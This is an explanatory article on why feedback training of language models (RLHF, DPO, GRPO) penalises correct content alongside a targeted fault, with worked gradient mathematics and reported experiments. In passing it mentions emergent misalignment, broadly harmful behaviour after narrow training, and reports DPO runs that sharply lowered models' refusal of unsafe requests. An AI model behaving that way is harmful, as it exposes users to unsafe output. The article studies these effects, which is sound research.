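# Why it is hard to train a language model out of one harmful behaviour without penalising the correct content around it

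## How models are trained on feedback, and what the feedback leaves unsaid

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on feedback. People or other programs judge the text a model writes, and training then makes approved text more likely and rejected text less likely. The judgement usually covers a whole response, even though a response can be good in most respects and bad in one.

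Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that sorts a list of names. The model returns working code, but a comment above it insults an ethnic group. A comment is a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. A rater marks the response bad. Anyone reading it would see that the bigotry is the fault and the sorting is fine, but the training procedure receives only the mark. The target property is the one feature that the feedback aims to change, which here is bigotry. It is hard to change the target property everywhere it occurs without changing anything else.

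### From a mark to a changed model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and produces a response by repeating the prediction. Each prediction is a set of probabilities. After "def sort_", for example, a model might give "names" a high probability and "bananas" almost none. The system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The sorting function with its comment might be eighty tokens long. The model produced both the code and the insult by this process, so changing its behaviour means changing the probabilities.

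Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text, including both working code and racial abuse. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. People write example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them, given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the assistant model InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors and a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. The model is trained to imitate every answer in such a set. If a contractor answered the sorting request with clean code, the model would become more likely to write clean code, but the method has no way to penalise a bad response.

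In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, while in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers saw two responses at each step of a conversation. Two responses with a label for the better one form a preference pair. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update called the policy gradient makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts RLHF,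 which works on whole responses, with fine-tuning, which updates the model token by token.

Some methods train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. For code and mathematics, developers often replace human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such a check would make the problem worse for the sorting function, because the code passes whatever the comment contains, and the model would receive full reward for the insult as well as the sort.

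All these methods end by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its probabilities depend. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a slight change would affect the training objective, and training then moves the weights a small step in the direction that improves it. Ananthaswamy's *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* describes this as apportioning blame among the weights. A model uses many of the same weights for Python, condolence letters and history essays, and the usual design doesn't reserve some for comments and others for code. Training on one response therefore also changes the probabilities of other responses that no rater has seen.

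Feedback on some responses also changes how a model responds to other prompts. This is useful, since otherwise a few tens of thousands of comparisons could hardly improve a model that receives an endless variety of prompts. But it also causes spillover, meaning changes in content, properties or contexts that the feedback did not target. For example, after RLHF, OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse on some public language benchmarks, and the team tried to repair the loss by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

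### What the mark leaves open

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output, or of the network, were responsible for a good or bad result. The problem is older than language models. A checkers program that loses a game has made dozens of moves, and the loss alone does not show which of them was the mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes a similar problem in language models, where the reward usually arrives at the end and carries little information about which token, reasoning step or use of a tool caused the outcome. In the sorting example, the mark does not show which tokens were at fault, which property of those tokens was wrong, or which of the network's internal components should change.

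Perhaps fifteen of the eighty tokens make up the insult, but the mark covers all eighty. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes this mismatch as a general problem, because supervision is almost always a single final outcome while the update has to act on every token. The simplest methods penalise the correct sorting line as much as the insult. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the opposite case, in which an attempt at a mathematics problem happens to reach the right answer and training also reinforces every wrong turn along the way. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw".

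Correct sorting code also appears in responses that raters like, so over many examples the blame on the code may largely cancel out while the blame on the insults adds up. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses. Some training methods, including InstructGPT's, also train a network to estimate at each token how well the response is going. This gives a rough local signal, though Zhang notes that the quality of these estimates is still debated.

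The problem is harder when tasks are long. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A wrong tool call on the third turn can receive the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang also shows that when part of the agent's environment is hidden, a record of the text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine whether a given action helped or hurt.

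Even if the rater highlights the comment, so that it is clear which tokens the low mark is for, the reason for the mark is still unclear. The comment is bigoted, but it is also rude, informal and irrelevant to sorting, and it mentions an ethnic group. The low mark could be for any of these, or for including a comment at all. A model that stopped writing comments would satisfy the rater on this prompt, and so would a model that never mentioned ethnic groups.

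A preference pair helps identify the behaviour being penalised only if its two responses differ in little else. Pairing the bigoted response with the same code and no comment would not distinguish the bigotry from the commenting. It would be better to pair it with the same code and a polite comment of similar length in the same place. But responses sampled from a model tend to differ in many ways, such as variable names, length, tone and sorting method.

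Raters often know the reason for their verdict, but the training procedure discards it. The form OpenAI's contractors used had a box for "Denigrates a protected class", yet the reward model learned only from their rankings. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, which are more specific than a single mark of "bad". However, they mostly let the crowdworkers interpret the two ideas as they saw fit, and a choice of the more harmful response still did not record what the harm was. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for automatic scoring. A score shows whether an attempt went wrong, while an error message or a written evaluation can also show what went wrong.

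A model that learns to avoid the wrong property can serve some groups of people worse. The InstructGPT paper warned that making models less toxic can reduce their ability to model text from under-represented groups, because prejudice in the training data links those groups with toxic language. The model in the sorting example would have this problem if it learned to avoid mentions of the ethnic group instead of the insult.

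Even a full description of the fault in words would not determine where in the network to make the change, because many different adjustments would make this comment less likely after this prompt. Training could weaken whatever represents contempt for the group, weaken the habit of opening a function with a comment, or build a narrow exception that applies only to requests about sorting names. These adjustments may have the same effect on the rated response and differ only when someone asks the model for something else, such as a eulogy or a shell script.

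*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, calls learning "all-or-nothing" for this reason. Its example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the speech of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate, and the same update teaches smaller habits, such as using transitional phrases that begin with "So". Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a single direction of change contains both things the developer would like to keep and things the developer would like to remove. Goodfire is developing methods to separate them and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the problem follows from the way weights are shared. The most extreme form of spillover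 is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad output.

Two of these difficulties had names in reinforcement learning before language models made them pressing. Tavakoli's 2021 thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, distinguishes temporal credit assignment, which concerns the actions in a sequence that led to an outcome, from structural credit assignment, which concerns the internal decisions that produced an action. Dividing blame among tokens is a temporal problem, and dividing it among components is a structural one. Doubt about which property the rater meant fits neither category very well, because it can remain even when we know exactly where the fault lies in the text.

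### How to tell whether a correction worked

Three measurements define success in the example: bigoted comments become rarer when users ask for code, the code passes its tests as often as before, and bigotry also becomes rarer outside code, in emails, jokes and stories.

The test results measure specificity, which is how far feedback changes only the target property. They measure it only partly, because a model can pass every test and still lose its useful comments or its willingness to discuss an ethnic group's history. The amount of bigotry outside code measures coverage, which is how far a correction carries over to the same fault in new contexts. Without these two measures, a fall in bigoted comments means little, because a model that refused to write any code would show the same fall. The table lists some lessons a model might learn from the rater's mark, and what would result if it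 learned each one perfectly.

| Lesson learned | Bigoted comments in code | Code and other good content | Bigotry outside code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid this exact insult | Other insults remain | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Write no comments | Disappear | Code works, useful comments disappear | Unchanged |
| Avoid this way of sorting | Little change | Code may fail more tests | Unchanged |
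| Never mention ethnic groups | Mostly disappear | History and census work suffer | Falls |
| Write nothing bigoted | Disappear | Unchanged | Falls |

Researchers who work on model editing, which changes single facts in a network, such as who holds an office, arrived at much the same measurements. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) lists reliability (the model gives the edited fact correctly), generalization (it also does so for equivalent versions of the question) and locality, sometimes called specificity (its answers to unrelated questions don't change). These three measures are still standard in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). Facts are the easier case, because it is fairly clear which questions a new president should affect. People disagree about which outputs a correction for bigotry should affect. A historian may want a model to quote a racist pamphlet, and a programmer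 building a moderation filter may need a list of slurs. Before anyone can measure specificity for the sorting example, someone has to decide whether such outputs belong to the fault or to the good content around it.

Specificity and coverage can conflict because both depend on how far a change spreads. For coverage, a lesson from one Python comment has to reach emails and jokes, which look nothing like Python. For specificity, it must not affect the sorting code in the same response. A small update, or one that takes hold only in contexts close to the rated one, is likely to spare the code but leave the bigoted emails unchanged. A larger update, or one based on more varied examples, should reach the emails but is more likely to damage something else. Model editing involves the same conflict. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) plots editing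 methods by their generality and locality and describes the relation between the two as a trade-off.

The trade-off comes from poorly targeted updates and is not logically necessary. The last row of the table does well on every measurement, and a person told "the code is fine, drop the racism" could easily comply. If training could identify bigotry as the problem and change only the components that produce it, a wider correction would not have to do more damage.

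## The mathematics of a penalty on a whole response

In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient turns a rater's score into a change in the model's weights. Its derivation shows why a penalty for the insult also applies to the correct sorting code, and why, under ideal conditions, the penalty on the code should cancel out.

### One number for every token

Let x be the prompt, y a response and R(y) its reward, and write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Training tries to raise the average reward J that the model would earn if it answered the same prompt over and over:

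J = Σ π(y | x) R(y), added up over every possible response y.

A gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network. Each slope is the rate at which some quantity changes as that weight changes. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x). Nobody can add this up over every possible response. But calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and with that substitution the sum becomes an average over responses that the model actually writes, which a developer can estimate from a handful of samples:

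∇J = average of R(y) ∇log π(y | x).

The model generates one token at a time, so π(y | x) is a product of token probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The reward R(y), which is given only after the last token, multiplies the whole sum, so every token's term has the same multiplier.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula reinforces the good responses, while the bad one contributes nothing to the gradient. The bad response becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. This makes gradient estimates from small samples less noisy without changing the average gradient. The difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage, and it is negative for a response that scores below the baseline.

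Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a second network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, drops that network and so, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, uses much less memory. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes

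advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Lambert notes that every token in a response gets this same value. In a variant of the method where a grader scores each intermediate step, a token's advantage depends only on the scores still to come. When the only score comes at the end, it applies equally to every token.

Suppose the model answers the sorting request four times. Three responses don't contain the insult and get a reward of 1, and one contains it and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each response without the insult gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, and the one with the insult gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732. In that response, the sixty-five tokens of correct code get the same −1.732 as the fifteen tokens of the insult.

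*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) gives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction p of the group is acceptable, each acceptable response gets +√((1−p)/p) and each unacceptable one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The penalty grows as unacceptable responses become rarer. Each gets −2.65 when one response in eight is unacceptable, and −7.94 when one in 64 is. The code around an insult therefore gets its largest penalty late in training, when the model has almost stopped writing insults.

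The same advantage doesn't affect every token equally, however. The network computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. A colon at the end of a function header might have had a probability of 0.99, so its slope is 0.01 and the penalty barely changes it. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a slope of 0.95. The penalty therefore has little effect on much of the routine syntax and is concentrated where the model had real alternatives, which include the insult but also the choice of sorting method and the decision to write a comment at all.

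### Why the blame on correct code can cancel

Uniform blame is less crude than it looks. Take one position in the response and hold fixed all the text before it. Suppose that the next token, say the choice between "names" and "items" as a variable name, has no bearing on whether the response ends up containing an insult. The advantage is then independent of the token, and the average update splits into two factors:

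average of (advantage × ∇log π) = (average advantage) × (average of ∇log π).

The right-hand factor is zero because the slopes of the log-probabilities cancel when averaged over the tokens that the model itself would choose. Raising one token's probability lowers the others by the same total. So the expected update for an irrelevant token is exactly zero, however large the penalty on the response. On average, the penalty affects only tokens that make an insult more or less likely than the model's other options at that point. GRPO thus gives an unbiased estimate of the right update for each token without anyone labelling tokens. This is the best argument against worrying about penalties on whole responses, and its mathematics is correct.

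*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves a version that applies to a single group of samples. When several responses open with identical text, the shared tokens effectively receive the mean reward of those responses. If all four sorting functions begin with the same import line, its tokens get +0.577 three times and −1.732 once. These sum to zero, so the import line receives no net penalty.

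Suppose the three clean responses call Python's built-in sort, while the offending one uses a heap, a less common but correct method. No clean response contains the heap code, so nothing offsets its advantage of −1.732. If one of the clean responses had also used a heap, with the same opening lines, those lines would have a mean reward of 0.5 and an effective advantage of −0.577. Training would then make the opening of an acceptable response less likely. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a defect of GRPO and propose changing how it weights tokens. They also found that responses in a group often share their openings in training runs on mathematics problems, so the cancellation does occur in practice.

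Whether the pushes on the import line cancel exactly also depends on how the software averages over tokens. GRPO originally averaged within each response before combining the responses, so a token in a long response counted for less. If the clean responses have 65 tokens and the offending one has 80, the import line's pushes come to 3 × 0.577/65 − 1.732/80, or about +0.005 per token, so training slightly reinforces the line. If the offending response were shorter than the clean ones, training would discourage the line. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, most reinforcement learning libraries now weight all the tokens in a group equally, which restores the exact cancellation.

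### Where the cancellation fails

An average of zero holds only over many samples, and a group has only a few. Suppose one response in ten contains an insult, whatever sorting method it uses, and exactly one response in a group of four uses a heap. About 7% of the time, only the heap response contains an insult, and it gets −1.732. About 22% of the time, only one of the other three does, and the heap response gets +0.577. Weighted by their probabilities, these two scores cancel, so heaps are neither rewarded nor penalised on average. But if the penalty happens to come first, heaps become rarer, so later groups contain fewer of them and there are fewer chances to offset the penalty.

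More data doesn't remove the effect of correlation. Suppose insults occur only in code comments, and one comment in five is insulting. A response in which the model opens a comment has an expected reward of 0.8, while one without a comment has an expected reward of 1. The exact policy gradient, computed with unlimited samples, therefore makes the token that opens a comment less likely. This is correct by the standard of the reward, because writing fewer comments does reduce insults. The pressure ends once the model's comments are polite, since code with a comment and code without one then score the same. By then the model may have lost many of its useful comments, and the reward does nothing to restore them. GRPO often includes a term that penalises drift from the starting model, which helps restore the comments but also pushes the model back towards insults.

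The proof that irrelevant tokens average to zero also requires the samples to come from the current model. If a token makes up a share q of the data at some position but the current model gives it a probability of p, the average slope with respect to its score is q − p instead of zero. If heaps appear in 20% of an old batch of responses but only 5% of what the model now writes, a negative average advantage would push heaps down even though they have nothing to do with the insult. GRPO corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's push by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, but it also clips that ratio, so some tokens beyond the limit get no push. Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem by assuming one update per batch.

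Training on old or borrowed data can also penalise the same improbable text repeatedly. Suppose that after a comment mark the model gives "Sort" a probability of 0.70, "Return" 0.25 and a slur 0.05. A penalty of unit strength on the slur changes the three scores by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the new probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The slur has nearly gone, but "Return" has lost more than a quarter of its probability even though the penalty targeted only the slur. "Sort", which was already the most likely token, has gained all the probability the other two lost.

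In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is worse when the penalised text is already unlikely. Such text is rare in a model's own fresh samples, but training on a fixed dataset can use it repeatedly. Ren also tested whether rewards cancel the effect, using a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one, with sixteen possible tokens. Ren rewarded one set of random sequences and penalised another with equal strength. The model's predictions became more peaked, with probability concentrating on the tokens that were already likely, whereas full cancellation would have left them roughly unchanged. Rewards alone made the predictions flatter.

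### Shared weights

So far each token's probability might as well have had its own private set of weights. In a real network the weights are shared, and a short formula gives the approximate size of the spillover. Let b be the penalised response, A its advantage and η the step size. The update changes the weights by ηA ∇log π(b). To a first approximation, which holds for small steps, any other response a then changes by

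Δ log π(a) ≈ ηA × ∇log π(a) · ∇log π(b).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would make both responses more likely. Since A is negative, response a then becomes less likely along with b. Response a need not answer the same prompt as b. The probability of a sorting function written for a different user, or of a eulogy, will also change unless its gradient is perpendicular to that of the penalised response.

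Shared weights spread the effects of rewards as well as penalties from one response to another. In the running example, the insulting comment comes before the function, so the sorting line follows different text in the offending response than in the clean ones, and the exact cancellation for identical openings doesn't apply. But if the network processes that line in almost the same way after an insult as after a polite comment, the gradients are nearly equal, and the three pushes of +0.577 nearly offset the −1.732. The correct code is most at risk when it has no close counterpart in the approved responses, or when the insult changes how the network processes the lines that follow it.

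### Gradient entanglement in preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is one of the methods that need no reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on the two responses only through the gap between their log-probabilities, compared with the gap in a reference copy of the model:

loss = −log σ(β [current gap − reference gap]).

Here β is a constant that sets the strength of the training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the gap and falls as the gap widens. The gap can widen because the preferred response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both change in the same direction by different amounts.

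Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out which of these happens. Write g₊ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g₋ for that of the rejected one. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₊ − g₋, and the same first-order approximation as before gives

Δ log π(preferred) ≈ C (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)

Δ log π(rejected) ≈ C (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

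where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, its inner product with itself, and C is a positive number that depends on the step size, on β and on how well the model already separates the pair. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. With C set to 1, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and that of the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them widens by 3, so the loss falls and a developer watching only the loss would see nothing wrong. The table gives an example of each of the three possible cases.

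| Case | Squared length, preferred | Squared length, rejected | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the inner product of their gradients is smaller than the squared length of each gradient. This condition can fail when the two responses have a lot in common. Suppose the preferred response is clean code and the rejected one is the same code with an insult. If both become less likely, training damages the clean code, and if both become more likely, the insult appears more often. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a summarisation dataset, the preferred and rejected summaries tended to become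 less likely together. They observed that the rejected response's gradient is often longer, which favours this outcome.

Yuan and colleagues also traced the effect to individual tokens, using a simplified model in which two responses differ by a single token in the middle. The probabilities of the shared tokens before the difference don't change, and the preferred token becomes more likely. But the shared tokens after it become less likely in the preferred response, and the longer this shared ending is, the more probability the response as a whole loses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to isolate a fault, because the pair that best isolates the bigotry differs only in whether the comment is polite or bigoted.

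The shared ending loses probability because the slope is 1 − p, which is larger for less likely tokens. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model gives the shared tokens a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one. Suppose the sorting line has a probability of 0.9 after a polite comment and 0.6 after an insult. The reward for the line in the preferred response then has a slope of 0.1, while the penalty on the same line in the rejected response has a slope of 0.4. If the two contexts share the weights that produce the line, the penalty outweighs the reward. The pair that best identifies the target property therefore also exposes the correct code after the comment to a net penalty. A comment placed below the function would do less harm, since the code would come before the difference.

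Yuan and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-2 that supported the direction of these predictions. They trained the model to prefer the correct sentiment label for a statement over the wrong one. When each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When the same words followed the label in both responses, the preferred response became less likely, and it fell further with a longer ending. The gradients for the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while those for some identical tokens were almost parallel. But the preferred response fell even though the inner products weren't large enough to meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, which is a reason to use their equations to predict the direction of a change but not its size.

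### Similarity scores for responses and tokens

Computing full gradients for every pair in a large dataset takes a lot of computation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for a quantity that is easier to compute and predicts when the probability of the preferred response will fall, which they call likelihood displacement. Their analysis uses the last stage of the network, where the model has condensed the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists.

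"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" proves that, for single-token responses, the preferred token's probability is pushed down more when its unembedding aligns more closely with the rejected token's. Tokens gain probability when their unembeddings align with the difference between those two unembeddings. That difference can point well away from the preferred token's unembedding, since the subtraction removes whatever the two have in common. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can therefore raise the probability of "Yes".

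For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter too. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

CHES = S₊·S₋ − ‖S₊‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses embeddings instead of gradients. Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of thousands, and S₊ = (3, 1). If S₋ = (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S₋ = (1, 4), the score is 7 − 10 = −3, so the pair is safer. The exact theorem multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models they examined, so the score sets them all to 1.

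In one test by Razin and colleagues, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. A rejected response made of the preferred code plus an inserted insult is both similar to the preferred response and longer, so it scores near the top of the range. Razin and colleagues also define a version of the score that divides by the lengths, for developers who don't want to select pairs by length.

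Deng and colleagues extended the analysis to GRPO, where the question is which tokens of a penalised response do the most harm to the approved ones. Their theorem concerns the rate at which an approved response gains probability. This rate shrinks, and can turn negative, as the penalised tokens become more similar to the approved ones in a particular sense. The harm from one penalised token is a sum over every position in the approved response, and each term is a product of two factors:

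harm = Σ (similarity of prediction errors) × (similarity of hidden embeddings).

A prediction error is the difference between the token that appeared in the response and the model's predicted probabilities. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token that appeared is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the entry for every other token is minus the probability the model gave it.

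In the earlier example, the comment mark is followed by "Sort" with probability 0.70, "Return" with 0.25 and a slur with 0.05. If the approved and penalised responses have the same hidden embedding at this point, only the prediction errors matter. When both continue with "Sort", their errors are identical and the similarity is +0.155, so penalising "Sort" in one response lowers its probability in the other. When the approved response has "Sort" and the penalised one has the slur, the similarity is −0.195, so the penalty raises the probability of "Sort". But when the approved response has "Return", its similarity with the slur is +0.255, so a penalty on the slur alone still lowers the probability of "Return", in line with the squeezing effect.

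By the theorem, then, most of the danger comes from penalised tokens that repeat what an approved response does in a similar context. In the sorting example, these are the tokens of the correct code. GRPO multiplies the total by its penalty weight, here 1.732, while each approved response has an opposing effect with a weight of 0.577. Deng and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring tokens in mathematics problems were correct steps inside wrong answers, and they used the score to reduce the penalty on such tokens.

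Both analyses rely on the unconstrained features assumption, a strong simplification that treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, as if training could move the embedding of each possible stretch of text separately. In a real network, the same weights produce all the embeddings, so moving one moves others. Under the assumption, two different stretches of text share only the unembeddings, so a penalty on one can affect the other only through them. This leaves out everything that different texts share in the earlier layers, such as a component that represents an ethnic group in Python comments, emails and history essays. Neither score includes damage or benefit that spreads through such a component.

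Both theorems also describe a single instant of training, and embeddings that are similar at the start may no longer be similar after a thousand steps. Deng and colleagues ignore clipping and the penalty on drift, and assume that all responses to a prompt begin with different tokens. The last assumption excludes the shared import line, where the blame cancels exactly. In both teams' experiments, the scores still picked out damaging examples in real models far better than chance. But they rank examples and tokens by risk, and can't predict how many more tests the sorting code will fail.

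## Experiments that penalise whole responses

### Preference pairs

Razin and colleagues tested likelihood displacement using one prompt and two one-token responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to give one-word answers. Then they ran 100 steps of DPO to train it to prefer "No" to "Never", and repeated the test with other prompts. On average, the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40, even though the training compared only two ways of saying no.

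The reversal was brief, and by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to " no", in lower case with a space in front, a different token with the same meaning as the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. The kind of displacement depended on the model and its earlier training. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning, OLMo-1B showed only benign displacement, while some of the probability in another small model, Gemma-2B, still moved to "Yes".

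In a more realistic experiment, the damage remained at the end of training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They took about 430 such requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had each model write two responses to each. An automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to responses that complied, and a reward model ranked pairs of the same type. After one pass of DPO over the training pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on requests held out of training.

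Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs the rejected response was itself a refusal. It did what the developers wanted but lost on some smaller point, as correct code might lose because of its comment. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs in which both responses complied. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full set. Of five learning rates, they had chosen the highest at which training still reduced the loss, so a developer using a lower rate might see a smaller drop.

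Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response, and training on them raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. However, the filter discards most of the training set, leaving about 18 pairs, and when they kept more than 15% of the pairs, refusal rates fell again.

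A test on ordinary chat data suggests that similar wording is a poor guide to which pairs will cause displacement. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by several measures of similarity and ran DPO on groups of 512. The higher a group's CHES score, the further the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, barely predicted these shifts. Pairing the sorting function with a near-copy that differs only in its comment therefore won't necessarily cause displacement, but the pair would still need checking against the particular model, because the CHES score depends on the model's embeddings.

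### Single GRPO updates

GRPO can also make correct answers less likely, even though it learns from fresh samples and rewards the good ones directly. Deng and colleagues had small models write eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions, and kept the questions that drew both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, applied one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely for a sizeable share of the questions. Their likelihood rose very little for many questions in two models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

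The gains were smallest where the wrong answers were nearly right, or where an answer was right but in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues examined a wrong answer to a question about how many odd primes there are below 30. The answer lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and gives a total of 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole answer, including the list of primes, which also appears in the correct answers.

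Deng and colleagues then removed the penalties by setting every negative advantage to zero. The correct answers gained far more probability, several times more on many questions. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to completion this way, it averaged 39.8% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 19.1% before training. Penalties slowed the rise of the correct answers but seemed to help the model slightly overall. The 1.3-point difference is weak evidence, since about half of it comes from a single problem on a benchmark of 30. The experiment does show that a large gain in the probability of sampled correct answers need not produce a better model.

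The paper's own method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), still penalises wrong answers, but it reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose harm score, as defined in the paper's theorem, is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another by the same measure. In the answer about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which all belong to correct steps.

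In the single-update test, NTHR increased the gain in probability on every question. Sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, so it mattered which tokens the score selected. In full training, NTHR beat GRPO by an average of 0.8 to 2.4 points in all five comparisons, on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, on the 3-billion-parameter model, is the least secure because NTHR solved one more problem out of 30 on one benchmark and five more out of 40 on another, but did worse on two of the three larger benchmarks. NTHR also needs correct answers to the same question for comparison, so it could not pick out the code to spare if every response in a group contained an insult.

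### Search agents

When a task is longer, a penalty on the whole response can fall on more correct work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the returned documents, and then searches again or answers. Only the final answer earns a reward. Other researchers had already noticed that GRPO tends to break down on such tasks. In this study, the reward fell to zero within 300 training steps for all four versions of Qwen the team trained.

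Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability of correct responses fell slowly while the reward was still rising. After step 120 that probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. Deng, Li and colleagues repeated the single-update test at different stages. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions.

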